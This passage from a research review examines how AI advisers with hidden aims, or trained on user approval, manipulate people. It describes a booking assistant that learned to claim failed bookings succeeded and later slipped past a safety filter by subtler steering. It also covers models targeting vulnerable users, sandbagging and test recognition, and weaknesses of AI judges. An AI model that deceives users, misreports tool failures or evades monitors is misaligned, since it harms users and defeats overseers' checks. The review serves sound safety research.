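| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
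| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Among people who had first preferred the other fund, 62% switched after talking with a model that had only a hidden aim, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. The effect on money was smaller, with the share of people who staked their bonus rising by about eight percentage points. This measure seems to count everyone who staked their bonus, whichever fund they favoured, so the increase may show that the conversation made people more confident in their choice rather than that they followed the adviser.

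Outside finance, the effects on money were too small to distinguish from zero. The policy conversations did make people more willing to sign a petition, which costs nothing (39 or 40 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the cards).

Results also differed clearly between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit money even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A bank that tested its adviser only on British clients could misjudge the adviser's effect in other countries, and a test that measured only beliefs could miss changes in behaviour.

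Participants in these studies lost no savings. The researchers invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and never ran the market simulation that was supposed to determine the bonus. Participants could compare the model's claims with a short description of each fund, but could not have learned more from any outside source. The policy studies used real proposals, but participants couldn't look anything up because the researchers barred them from leaving the browser window. A real client could consult a friend or a comparison website, but would also have far more than £1 at stake. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

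### The reversed result in health

In the health studies, the model with only a hidden aim strengthened the beliefs of 50 per cent of people who had started neutral or in agreement, compared with 58 per cent for the cards. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.73, uncertainty range 0.58 to 0.93). The model also flipped fewer people, but that difference could be due to chance.

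One reason is that the health cards were unusually persuasive. They presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, whereas the financial cards quoted analysts. The health cards strengthened 58 per cent of beliefs, and the financial cards only 17 per cent. The cards are the baseline for every odds ratio, so this difference affects the comparison between subjects. The model with manipulative techniques strengthened 59 per cent of beliefs about supplements and 49 per cent of preferences about funds, yet its odds ratio was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. The finding that AI manipulates people most easily about money is therefore partly due to the weak financial cards.

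The model also conversed poorly about health. On a five-point scale, participants rated the version with only a hidden aim 2.78 for knowledge on health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and they found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the safeguards reduced its influence by making it dull, and that protection could easily disappear when a developer improves the model's conversation.

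Health was also the only subject in which instructions to manipulate made a large difference. With those instructions, 55 per cent of people changed their preference, compared with 41 per cent without them. The researchers did not count manipulative techniques in the health conversations, so it is unclear whether the techniques changed people's minds or the instructions produced a livelier conversation. Participants rated the model as more knowledgeable when it had the instructions.

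### An honest adviser for comparison

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how much of a conversation's effect comes from the adviser's hidden aim by giving some people an adviser without a hidden aim. The comparison with one-sided cards does not show this.

Each of the 233 participants considered three imagined situations with the help of GPT-4o. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop for a user with a stated budget. Others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

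Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that resembled a scam, one that exceeded the budget, and a low-priced one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated all four options out of ten, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative adviser had a hidden aim, which was to earn points. It received 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. It also had instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before each reply. A third adviser had the same aim and instructions, plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. All three received the user's answers to a short personality test.

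| Result | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section, where the hidden aim added 33 percentage points. The abstract gives different rates of harmful moves in purchases, 62.3 per cent with the manipulative adviser and 35.8 per cent with the neutral one, a difference of about 27 points. Some of those moves were from one harmful option to another, which may have left the person no worse off. Each participant made three decisions, which the main tests appear to treat as independent. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the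 paper suggests, although the gap is wide enough to remain clear even with considerable uncertainty.

Before the conversation, participants read the user's needs and budget and a description of every option. They could have rejected the overpriced product by comparing two numbers. They couldn't look up reviews, because the researchers gave the products no names or brands. Participants were choosing for an imaginary user and bought nothing, so the harm was simulated. They may have taken less care than they would with their own money, but they also had no personal need for the adviser to exploit.

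### Techniques that add little

An adviser with a hidden aim seems to gain little from manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues looked for their eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. Gemini used at least one in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a hidden aim. But the version told to manipulate changed the minds of 49 per cent of people who had disagreed with it, compared with 46 per cent for the version with only a hidden aim, a difference that could easily be chance.

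Sabour and colleagues similarly found that the list of strategies did not increase the number of people who moved to a harmful option. The list produced somewhat larger changes in average ratings for purchases, but smaller changes for personal problems. Their comparison isolates the effect of the list less well than Google DeepMind's, because the adviser without the list still had instructions to think about the user's weaknesses.

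Some techniques may be counterproductive. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change them when it had blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. None of the techniques was clearly associated with signing a petition or donating. These are only correlations, and causation could run the other way. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting its arguments.

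Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested automatic detectors of manipulation against real changes in belief. They had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. The model had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, a hidden aim meant to benefit the user or society in others, and no hidden aim in the rest. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as the claim that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even when the investments are high-risk.

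The researchers then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Some models consistently overestimated the changes, and others underestimated them.

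An adviser can pursue a hidden aim without using any recognisable technique. In the earlier example of the three funds, an adviser instructed to favour the risky fund can simply choose which true facts to mention, and none of the eight techniques covers leaving a fact out. Even when the adviser in Sabour and colleagues' experiment had a full list of strategies, it seldom applied obvious pressure. In conversations about purchases, it tried to make the user feel good in 29.8 per cent of its replies and diverted her attention in 23.1 per cent, but it created urgency in only 3.0 per cent and included fabricated information in only 3.9 per cent.

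The techniques count as process harm even when they fail. They appeared in 8.8 per cent of replies, although the model had instructions not to deceive. If they occurred independently, a conversation with five replies would have about a 37 per cent chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the figure lower.

### Advertising chosen by another component

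In the experiments described so far, the hidden aim was in the language model's instructions from the start. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a hybrid system in which a separate component chose what the model should promote. The component assigned each request to one of 576 topics and built a profile of the user from her messages. It then picked a brand at random from that topic's list of ten, as a stand-in for the auctions that sell advertising space online. The language model received the brand's description and instructions to work the brand subtly into its answer.

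The researchers recruited 179 people in the US for what they described as a study of a chatbot's personality. Participants wrote stories, planned meals and drafted cover letters with the chatbot, then used it as they liked for a few minutes. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw ones with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which made six groups of about 30 people.

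On average, the chatbot advertised products 7.87 times per conversation. Between 67 and 88 per cent of people in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." In the two groups with labels, about half had not noticed the "Sponsored" link, and at most four people clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop than clicked on the link. Asking the chatbot is natural in a conversation, but the explanation then comes from the same model that has instructions to advertise.

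People who received unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o gave the highest ratings of any group for helpfulness, credibility and relevance. The groups were small, so the ranking may not hold in larger ones, but it suggests that advertisements don't necessarily make a chatbot seem worse to its users. However, when a language model graded answers to a standard set of conversation tasks, the advertising version scored lower. That test used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and its questions may have been less suited to advertisements than meal plans are.

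The brands were real, so participants could look them up, and 27 people asked the chatbot follow-up questions about them. They could have learned what a product cost and whether others liked it, but not that the system had picked it at random from ten. Similarly, someone who checks her savings adviser's claims about the share fund may find that every fact is correct and still not learn why the adviser mentioned this fund and not another.

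The advertising could have harmed people by leading them to buy things they would not otherwise have bought, but Tang and colleagues did not measure purchases. Only seven participants clicked on any link in the chatbot's replies. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people recognise a hidden aim than about how much it harms them. Once participants learned about the advertising, many called the idea manipulative or intrusive.

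### Who becomes suspicious

Most people who received advice with a hidden aim thought it was good. In Google DeepMind's financial studies, participants rated how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision. The average was 3.80 out of 5 for the model with only a hidden aim and 3.82 for the one with manipulative techniques. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 87 per cent of people called the manipulative purchasing adviser helpful, compared with 98 per cent for the neutral one.

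Sabour and colleagues also counted participants who mentioned, without being asked, that the adviser seemed to have an ulterior motive. For purchases, no one with the neutral adviser mentioned this, compared with 13 per cent of those whose adviser had a hidden aim and 29 per cent of those whose adviser also had the list of strategies. For personal problems, the figures were 3, 8 and 10 per cent, and the differences could be due to chance. Asking participants directly might have revealed more suspicion, but it might also have given them the idea.

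For purchases, the psychological strategies made people more suspicious without moving more of them to a harmful option. Each group had only about 40 people, but if the pattern holds, a dishonest deployer would do better to give its interface a hidden aim without these strategies. Users would be most likely to notice the most obvious manipulation, so complaints would be a poor way to find people who had been manipulated more subtly.

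### Harm without a hidden aim

The neutral adviser, which was instructed to help and had the same list of options as the others, also led some people to choose harmful options. In 28.3 per cent of decisions about purchases, people moved to a harmful option after talking with it, almost as many as moved to the good one. If the abstract's figure of 35.8 per cent is right, harmful moves were more common than good ones.

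Sabour and colleagues suggest that the model may have been biased. It was also instructed to reassure people, which could have made it too ready to approve of a choice they already liked. Some of the changes in ratings may have had nothing to do with the adviser, because people often change their ratings when they reconsider a question. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed another group that rated the options twice without a conversation.

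### Reasons for a wrong verdict

When a back-end module's result is wrong, a fluent explanation from the language interface could make it more convincing.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, gave 1,192 participants a supposed fact-checking system. Each participant judged 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each judgement, the system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it.

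GPT-3, an early model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a statement and the beginning of a sentence, such as "This is FALSE because", and it completed the sentence. It was therefore justifying a verdict fixed in advance, much as an interface justifies the output of a back-end module. The researchers then selected the most relevant explanations, so participants saw better ones than GPT-3 usually wrote.

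A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the damage thus came from the verdict, and the explanation added a little under half as much.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues compare this to the way false news spreads faster because it is novel and emotional. Part of the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. If someone already rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise her rating by only one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three. The researchers also had not preregistered the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations.

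People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew a lot about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading the explanations. Participants reported their own knowledge, so this may reflect overconfidence more than expertise.

Participants did respond to faulty logic. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing when their claims, even if true, would not have proved the headline. For example, GPT-3 supported a headline about the television network Newsmax's plans to expand by saying that the network had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. A reader can notice without looking anything up that both claims could be true of a network with no plans to expand. For true headlines that the system called false, however, the researchers found no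 clear evidence that faulty logic made the explanations less convincing.

The harm was partly real, since some participants believed something false about the news after giving a rating. At the end, the researchers told participants that some of the feedback had been deceptive. Participants had no money at stake and little reason to look up the headlines, though many of the headlines were about public events that a reader could in principle check.

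A savings client can also look for gaps in the reasoning, but that would not protect her from the most likely error in a hybrid system. Suppose the adviser has failed to record that she needs a house deposit in two years. It tells her that she won't need the money for twenty years, so she has time to recover from a fall in share prices and can hold more shares. The reasoning has no gaps, and the interface has explained the optimiser's result correctly. She can find the mistake only if the explanation states the twenty-year assumption, because that is the only part she knows more about than the system does.

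## Tests of whether models manipulate without being told to

In most of the experiments where a model had a hidden aim, researchers wrote that aim into its instructions. A model acting as a savings adviser could also mislead clients without being told to, if its training had rewarded it for doing so. Some researchers have trained models by rewarding them for winning approval, to see what they learn, and others have examined how existing models talk. Most of this work uses language models in place of users, so it is better evidence of how models behave than of how they affect people.

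### When approval and benefit differ

Developers can train models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, as well as on ratings from paid annotators. User ratings are free, arrive continuously, and measure the satisfaction that keeps customers using a product.

Suppose the cautious client from the earlier example (γ = 5) tells her adviser that she plans to put half her £50,000 into the share fund. The adviser might give either of two replies, and she will follow whichever she gets. The approval rates are invented, and the benefits follow from the earlier table.

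| Reply | Clients who approve | Value to her, compared with leaving everything in savings |
|---|---|---|
| Warns her about the losses and suggests £10,000 | 60% | +£200 |
| Praises her plan | 80% | −£250 |

The bank collects conversations, keeps those with a thumbs-up, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process. If a fraction b of the replies praise the plan, the fraction after one round of training is

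new b = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.6(1 − b))

Each round multiplies the odds of praise by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. The next table starts with a model that praises the plan in one reply out of ten.

| Rounds of training | Replies that praise the plan | Average approval | Average value to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 62% | +£155 |
| 10 | 66% | 73% | −£99 |
| 20 | 97% | 79% | −£238 |

Approval rises throughout, so a bank that watched only the ratings would think the adviser was improving. The formula does not include the benefit to clients, so training does not tend to protect it. Starting with a better model only delays the problem. A model that at first praised the plan once in a thousand replies would still praise it in half of them after about 24 rounds. This kind of training could not reinforce a reply that the model never gave.

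Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why the responses users approve of are not always the ones that benefit them. People like to hear that they are right. They also rate a conversation before its consequences appear, and they often cannot see what the system did.

### The failed booking

Williams and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. After each round, they collected new conversations and trained the model again. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

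One of their four settings was a small hybrid system. A user asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, the assistant called a booking tool, and the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, or carried on as though it had never tried to book.

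This is direct evidence that a language interface can learn to misreport a back-end module without being told to. A savings adviser would face the same incentive if a client asked it to sell her shares and the order failed.

In a second setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, which resembled therapy, it encouraged violence, theft or drug use when the user already wanted to do these things. In the fourth, it agreed with users' political views, however extreme. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training, and the team found similar ones in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

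The simulated users rewarded harmful replies. In the advice setting, for instance, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and so rated the rest of the conversation highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Their results show how training on such ratings affects a model, but they don't establish how many real users would give them.

### Two users in a hundred

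Feedback from sensible users outweighs feedback from the rest if the model treats everyone alike, but a model that can tell users apart gets better feedback by treating them differently.

Suppose 98 clients in 100 approve of warnings 60 per cent of the time and of praise 40 per cent of the time. The other two approve of warnings 30 per cent of the time and of praise 90 per cent of the time. An adviser that warns everyone gets an average approval of 59.4 per cent, and one that praises everyone gets 41 per cent. An adviser that warns the 98 and praises the two gets 60.6 per cent. Singling out the two clients raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points, but that is enough for training to favour it.

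Williams and colleagues found this pattern in the therapy setting when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful replies. The model received a short description of each user. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those who sounded gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and to give the rest appropriate advice. It learned to target the vulnerable users even when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

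Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the change. Even when every user in training had rewarded harmful replies, the models often scored about the same as before. When only 2 per cent had done so, the scores did not change. Averaging over typical users can hide a model's misbehaviour with very few of them, so a bank's own quality checks could miss it too.

Two attempts to prevent the damage had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on the public tests but did little to change the model's behaviour with the therapy users, even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each training round. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, a subtler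 tactic that got past the filter and also earned approval.

### Paid raters and biased users

In a related study, Wen and others (2024) examined models trained on the judgements of real people. According to Williams and colleagues, the training led models to mislead these evaluators on factual and coding questions, so that they accepted wrong answers as correct. The stakes were lower than in the therapy conversations, but the finding shows that the mechanism does not require simulated raters.

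Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters should be harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. An AI savings adviser that knows its client's age, worries and past choices can tailor its tactics to that client. The ordinary commercial use of ratings also carries some risk. OpenAI discovered this in 2025, when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was excessively flattering.

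A more recent experiment supports the general mechanism in larger models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, took four open models with between 27 and 235 billion parameters and trained them on conversations rated highly by simulated users, some normal and some biased. To test honesty, they asked each model a question neutrally, to find out what it treated as true, and then asked again under pressure to say something else. Models trained on conversations that biased users rated highly contradicted their neutral answers more often than models trained on those that normal users rated highly.

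The effect was larger when models imitated the favoured conversations, as in the savings example, than when they were trained with KTO, which also learns from disliked ones. The honesty test detected damage, whereas Williams and colleagues' sycophancy and toxicity tests had largely missed it. The two results are compatible, since the teams used different models and measured different things, but they show how much the choice of test can affect whether a model appears undamaged.

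### Techniques in ordinary conversation

Training experiments show what a model can learn under conditions that researchers design, whereas audits examine models that people already use. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined how five such models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, replied to everyday requests for information or advice.

The study used 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and shortened each to a question. A language model then played the user in 6,000 conversations, each in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. The assistant was told to be as persuasive as possible in some conversations and given only minimal instructions in the rest. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each reply for 40 persuasive techniques.

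When models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies still contained at least one persuasive technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9 per cent of replies, and encouragement and the use of evidence were also among the top six. An adviser who gave a reason when answering a client's question would count as using a persuasive technique. Most of what the audit found could therefore be rational persuasion, and Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a technique's presence does not show that a message persuades anyone.

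Framing, the second most common technique, appeared in 34.3 per cent of replies. It is harder to classify because the count does not separate fair presentations of the facts from one-sided ones.

Only 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts contained a technique, and 22.6 per cent appealed to logic. People used negative emotions or their own experience more often than the models did, and some used threats, which never appeared in the models' replies. Length probably explains part of the difference, because a long reply has room for more techniques than a short comment.

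The models' style varied considerably with the subject of the conversation. In conversations about mental health, 53.1 per cent of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6 per cent overall. Encouragement may be what a distressed person needs, but Poungpeth and colleagues warn that it could also validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help. Telling these cases apart would require checking what the replies encouraged people to do.

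### A benchmark that supplies the motive

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested for manipulation directly, using 1,000 scenarios, 200 in each of five categories: emotional support, unclear rules, public issues, shopping and life plans. Thirteen models each played an assistant for four turns, while GPT-4o played a user with a specified personality and weaknesses. A separate copy of GPT-4o then scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency and encouraging dependence, for a maximum total of 150.

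Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, and each scored clearly higher than any of the other nine models. High general ability did not always bring a high score. GPT-5.4 ranked near the top of a public leaderboard of model quality but was among the nine lower-scoring models. Two strategies, denying facts that the user had stated and persisting in an exposed error, appeared in none of the 13,000 conversations.

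The models had instructions, so these scores don't measure how often models manipulate without being told to. The standard prompt called the model a "dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a hidden performance target and listed the user's vulnerabilities. It told the model to plan in private how to reach the target and never to mention it. The benchmark therefore belongs with the experiments on hidden aims, except that a language model played the person being advised.

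The scoring rules make this worse. An assistant uses "strategic sandbagging" if it has a goal in its private planning but presents itself to the user as neutral. A model that obeyed the prompt by pursuing its target without disclosing it would earn points for this almost automatically. The same is true of "tactical deception", and both are among the three highest-scoring strategies.

Yue and colleagues also tested two models under different instructions. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its average score by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and by 1.03 for emotional blackmail. Telling it to put a particular outcome first raised those scores by 0.70 and 0.36. For GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user held to its own judgement. A deployer's instructions can therefore do much more harm with one model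 than with another.

DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for sandbagging and tactical deception rose when it was told to be objective. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model was wording its replies more cautiously. Alternatively, the judge may have mistaken real neutrality for disguised neutrality, in which case the benchmark would penalise the behaviour that a bank should want from its adviser.

### Who was persuaded

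Liu and colleagues report a persuasion rate of 98.8 per cent for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were instructed to reverse another language model's opinion on a controversial topic. They counted any movement in the intended direction as success.

An earlier edition of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tested the same persuader models on people and on another model. Each of 8,913 people discussed three topics, such as nuclear energy or a ban on disposable plastic, with a model that posed as a helpful assistant while steering them. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after talking to it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini in the role of the person, giving it starting opinions drawn from the same range.

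| Persuading model | Success with people | Success with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Most models did far better against o4-mini than against people, but the gap varied between models. GPT-4o was the second most successful persuader against o4-mini and the second least successful against people. Across the nine models tested on both, the two rankings correlate at only about 0.5, so a developer who used o4-mini to choose the least persuasive model for an interface could easily choose wrongly. Researchers could correct for the gap if it were the same for every persuader, and the 2025 edition suggests that simulated people might become useful in this way.

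Between about 15 and 28 per cent of conversations with people, depending on the model, moved them away from the model's position. Such reversals were rare among the simulated users in the 2026 experiment.

Developers can also make a simulated user harder to persuade. Liu and colleagues trained one, a small Qwen model, on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people resist persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4 moved the simulated user's opinions by an average of 4.09 points before this training and 1.80 points afterwards. It had moved people's opinions by 2.36 points. The simulated user was too easy to persuade before training and apparently too hard to persuade afterwards, although the researchers may not have used the same topics for all three figures.

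CogManip's simulated user influenced the results even more directly. Its instructions gave it a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted one of its weaknesses. If it followed them literally and the assistant targeted a weakness in all four turns, it would waver at least once in 76 to 97 per cent of conversations, however clumsy the attempts. Yue and colleagues' finding that some strategies weaken users more than others may therefore reveal little about people.

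Training experiments that use easily persuaded simulated users probably overestimate how quickly a model learns to manipulate. They may also miss some dangers, because a simulated bank client is never lonely or tired and hasn't built up years of trust in the bank that an adviser could exploit.

### Errors by AI judges

Most of these studies also rely on a language model to decide what counts as manipulation. Small errors add up when the checklist is long. Suppose a judge checks for 40 techniques and wrongly reports each one in 2 per cent of the replies that lack it. If the errors are independent, the judge will report at least one technique in 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55 per cent, of replies that contain none. A claim that nearly every reply contains a technique therefore deserves less attention than the rates for particular techniques.

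Researchers check a judge against human judgements, but people disagree too. Two annotators who prepared the checks for *Spontaneous Persuasion* labelled 53 model replies. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.847 when every label counted equally but 0.597 when every technique counted equally. They probably agreed well on common techniques and less well on rare ones. Several tactics that would matter most in a savings adviser, such as pressure to decide quickly, are rare.

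In CogManip, the judge's instructions encouraged it to find manipulation. Under them, one extra sentence of empathy could count, and the judge was not to give a zero lightly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.459 with those of human annotators, after an adjustment for how harshly each annotator scored. That is well above chance, but the human scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the judge's. Yue and colleagues treat the correlation as strong support for the judge. It seems adequate for comparing averages over hundreds of conversations but too weak for deciding whether a particular conversation was manipulative.

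The judge also scored how well the simulated user resisted, and these scores tended to be lower where the manipulation scores were higher (a correlation of −0.89). The same model gave both scores from the same conversation, so reading a reply as sinister could have affected both.

An AI judge can also be too lenient. Williams and colleagues' judges recognised harmful replies in the therapy and political settings, but often missed the harm when the booking assistant steered people away from a booking. Each of the assistant's sentences might have come from a considerate travel agent, so to recognise the problem, a judge had to know that the booking tool had just failed and believe that this was why the assistant had mentioned the weather. A judge of a hybrid system should therefore see the back-end module's output alongside the conversation.

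### Tests that a model can recognise

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told models to lower their scores on a general knowledge test to a particular target. Models that were better at following instructions were also better at hitting the target. The experiment shows that models can hide an ability when told to, but not that they hide manipulation on their own initiative.

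A model that recognizes an artificial scenario could distort test results in either direction. It may be more careful than usual if it treats the conversation as a safety test, or it may treat a prompt listing a "hidden KPI" and "user vulnerabilities" as a request to play a villain. Testers could reduce both problems by inserting test cases into ordinary traffic, with real deployer instructions and no unusual labels.

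A model can also pass a test without detecting it, if the test includes none of the users it would manipulate. The therapy model that targeted 2 per cent of users behaved well unless a user resembled those who had rewarded harmful replies in training, so a test without such users would not trigger the harmful behaviour. Testers who know how a model was trained can look for these users in the training data, as Williams and colleagues recommend, but a bank that buys a finished model usually cannot.

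### Habits of speech and pursuit of a goal

Many of the techniques in these audits may be habits. A model trained on millions of encouraging messages will write encouraging messages, whether or not they achieve anything. *Spontaneous Persuasion* offers some evidence for this, because it found that the mix of techniques changed little across the 15 kinds of user response. Someone trying to persuade a client would probably change tactics when the client began to argue.

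The mix of techniques changed when the models had an instruction to persuade. They appealed to logic somewhat more often (77.4 per cent of replies) and used much more framing. Prompts for the user to reflect on the question fell from about 21 per cent of replies to 3.7 per cent. A drop in these prompts may therefore be a better warning sign than a large number of reasons.

The booking assistant looks more like a system pursuing a goal. It told some users that the booking had succeeded and discouraged others from booking, and both tactics avoided a bad rating. When a filter penalised the first tactic, the second became more common. But this change happened over rounds of training, which could have strengthened each tactic separately, so it does not show that the model chose between them during a conversation. That distinction does not matter under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because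 the system did better on its training objective by misleading people.

Williams and colleagues asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive them for their own benefit. It rarely included explicitly harmful motives. The model's explanations had changed during training to fit the rewarded behaviour, even though the explanations themselves were never rewarded. They may not describe how the model arrived at its replies, so searching them for openly selfish motives would be a poor way to detect a manipulative model.

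A better test would vary which recommendation earns the bank money. A tester could give the adviser two funds of equal merit and mention in its background documents, without comment, that the bank earns a commission on one of them. In half of the conversations, the commission would be on the other fund. An adviser that was enthusiastic out of habit would praise both funds equally, while one that was trying to increase the bank's income would favor whichever fund carried the commission.

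## Evidence from use outside the laboratory

Researchers who study persuasion usually choose the subject of the conversation and pay people to take part. In ordinary use, people decide what to ask a chatbot and can stop whenever they like. In a long experiment under these conditions, covert persuasion barely changed political opinions. However, records of real conversations contain signs of influence that nobody seems to have planned.

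### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

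Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla preregistered his plan for the experiment, so he could not easily choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

The covert effect may be indistinguishable from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance differences between two such groups would typically shift the estimated effect by 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations. Roughly, then, the true effect could be zero or as much as 0.1, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

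Kalla, who has worked on both kinds of study, concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, including Kalla, language models changed more minds than a campaign video did, but the researchers had chosen the topics.

### How often the subject comes up

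The covert chatbot could argue only with people who mentioned the policy. The average presumably includes everyone in the group, even someone who spent eight weeks asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets. A simple formula separates the quantities that it combines:

average effect = f × e × r

Here f is the fraction of people who discussed the policy with the chatbot, e is the discussion's immediate effect, and r is the fraction of that effect that remained at the final survey. Someone who discussed the policy in the second week had plenty of time to return towards their original opinion before that survey. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

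The table shows how many people would have to discuss the policy to produce an average of 0.034. The effects and the amounts remaining are assumptions, except the effect of 0.36, which comes from Kalla's open conversation.

| Immediate effect of a covert discussion | Amount remaining at the survey | People who would have to discuss the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 100% | 9% |
| 0.36 | 40% | 24% |
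| 0.18 | 40% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 68% |

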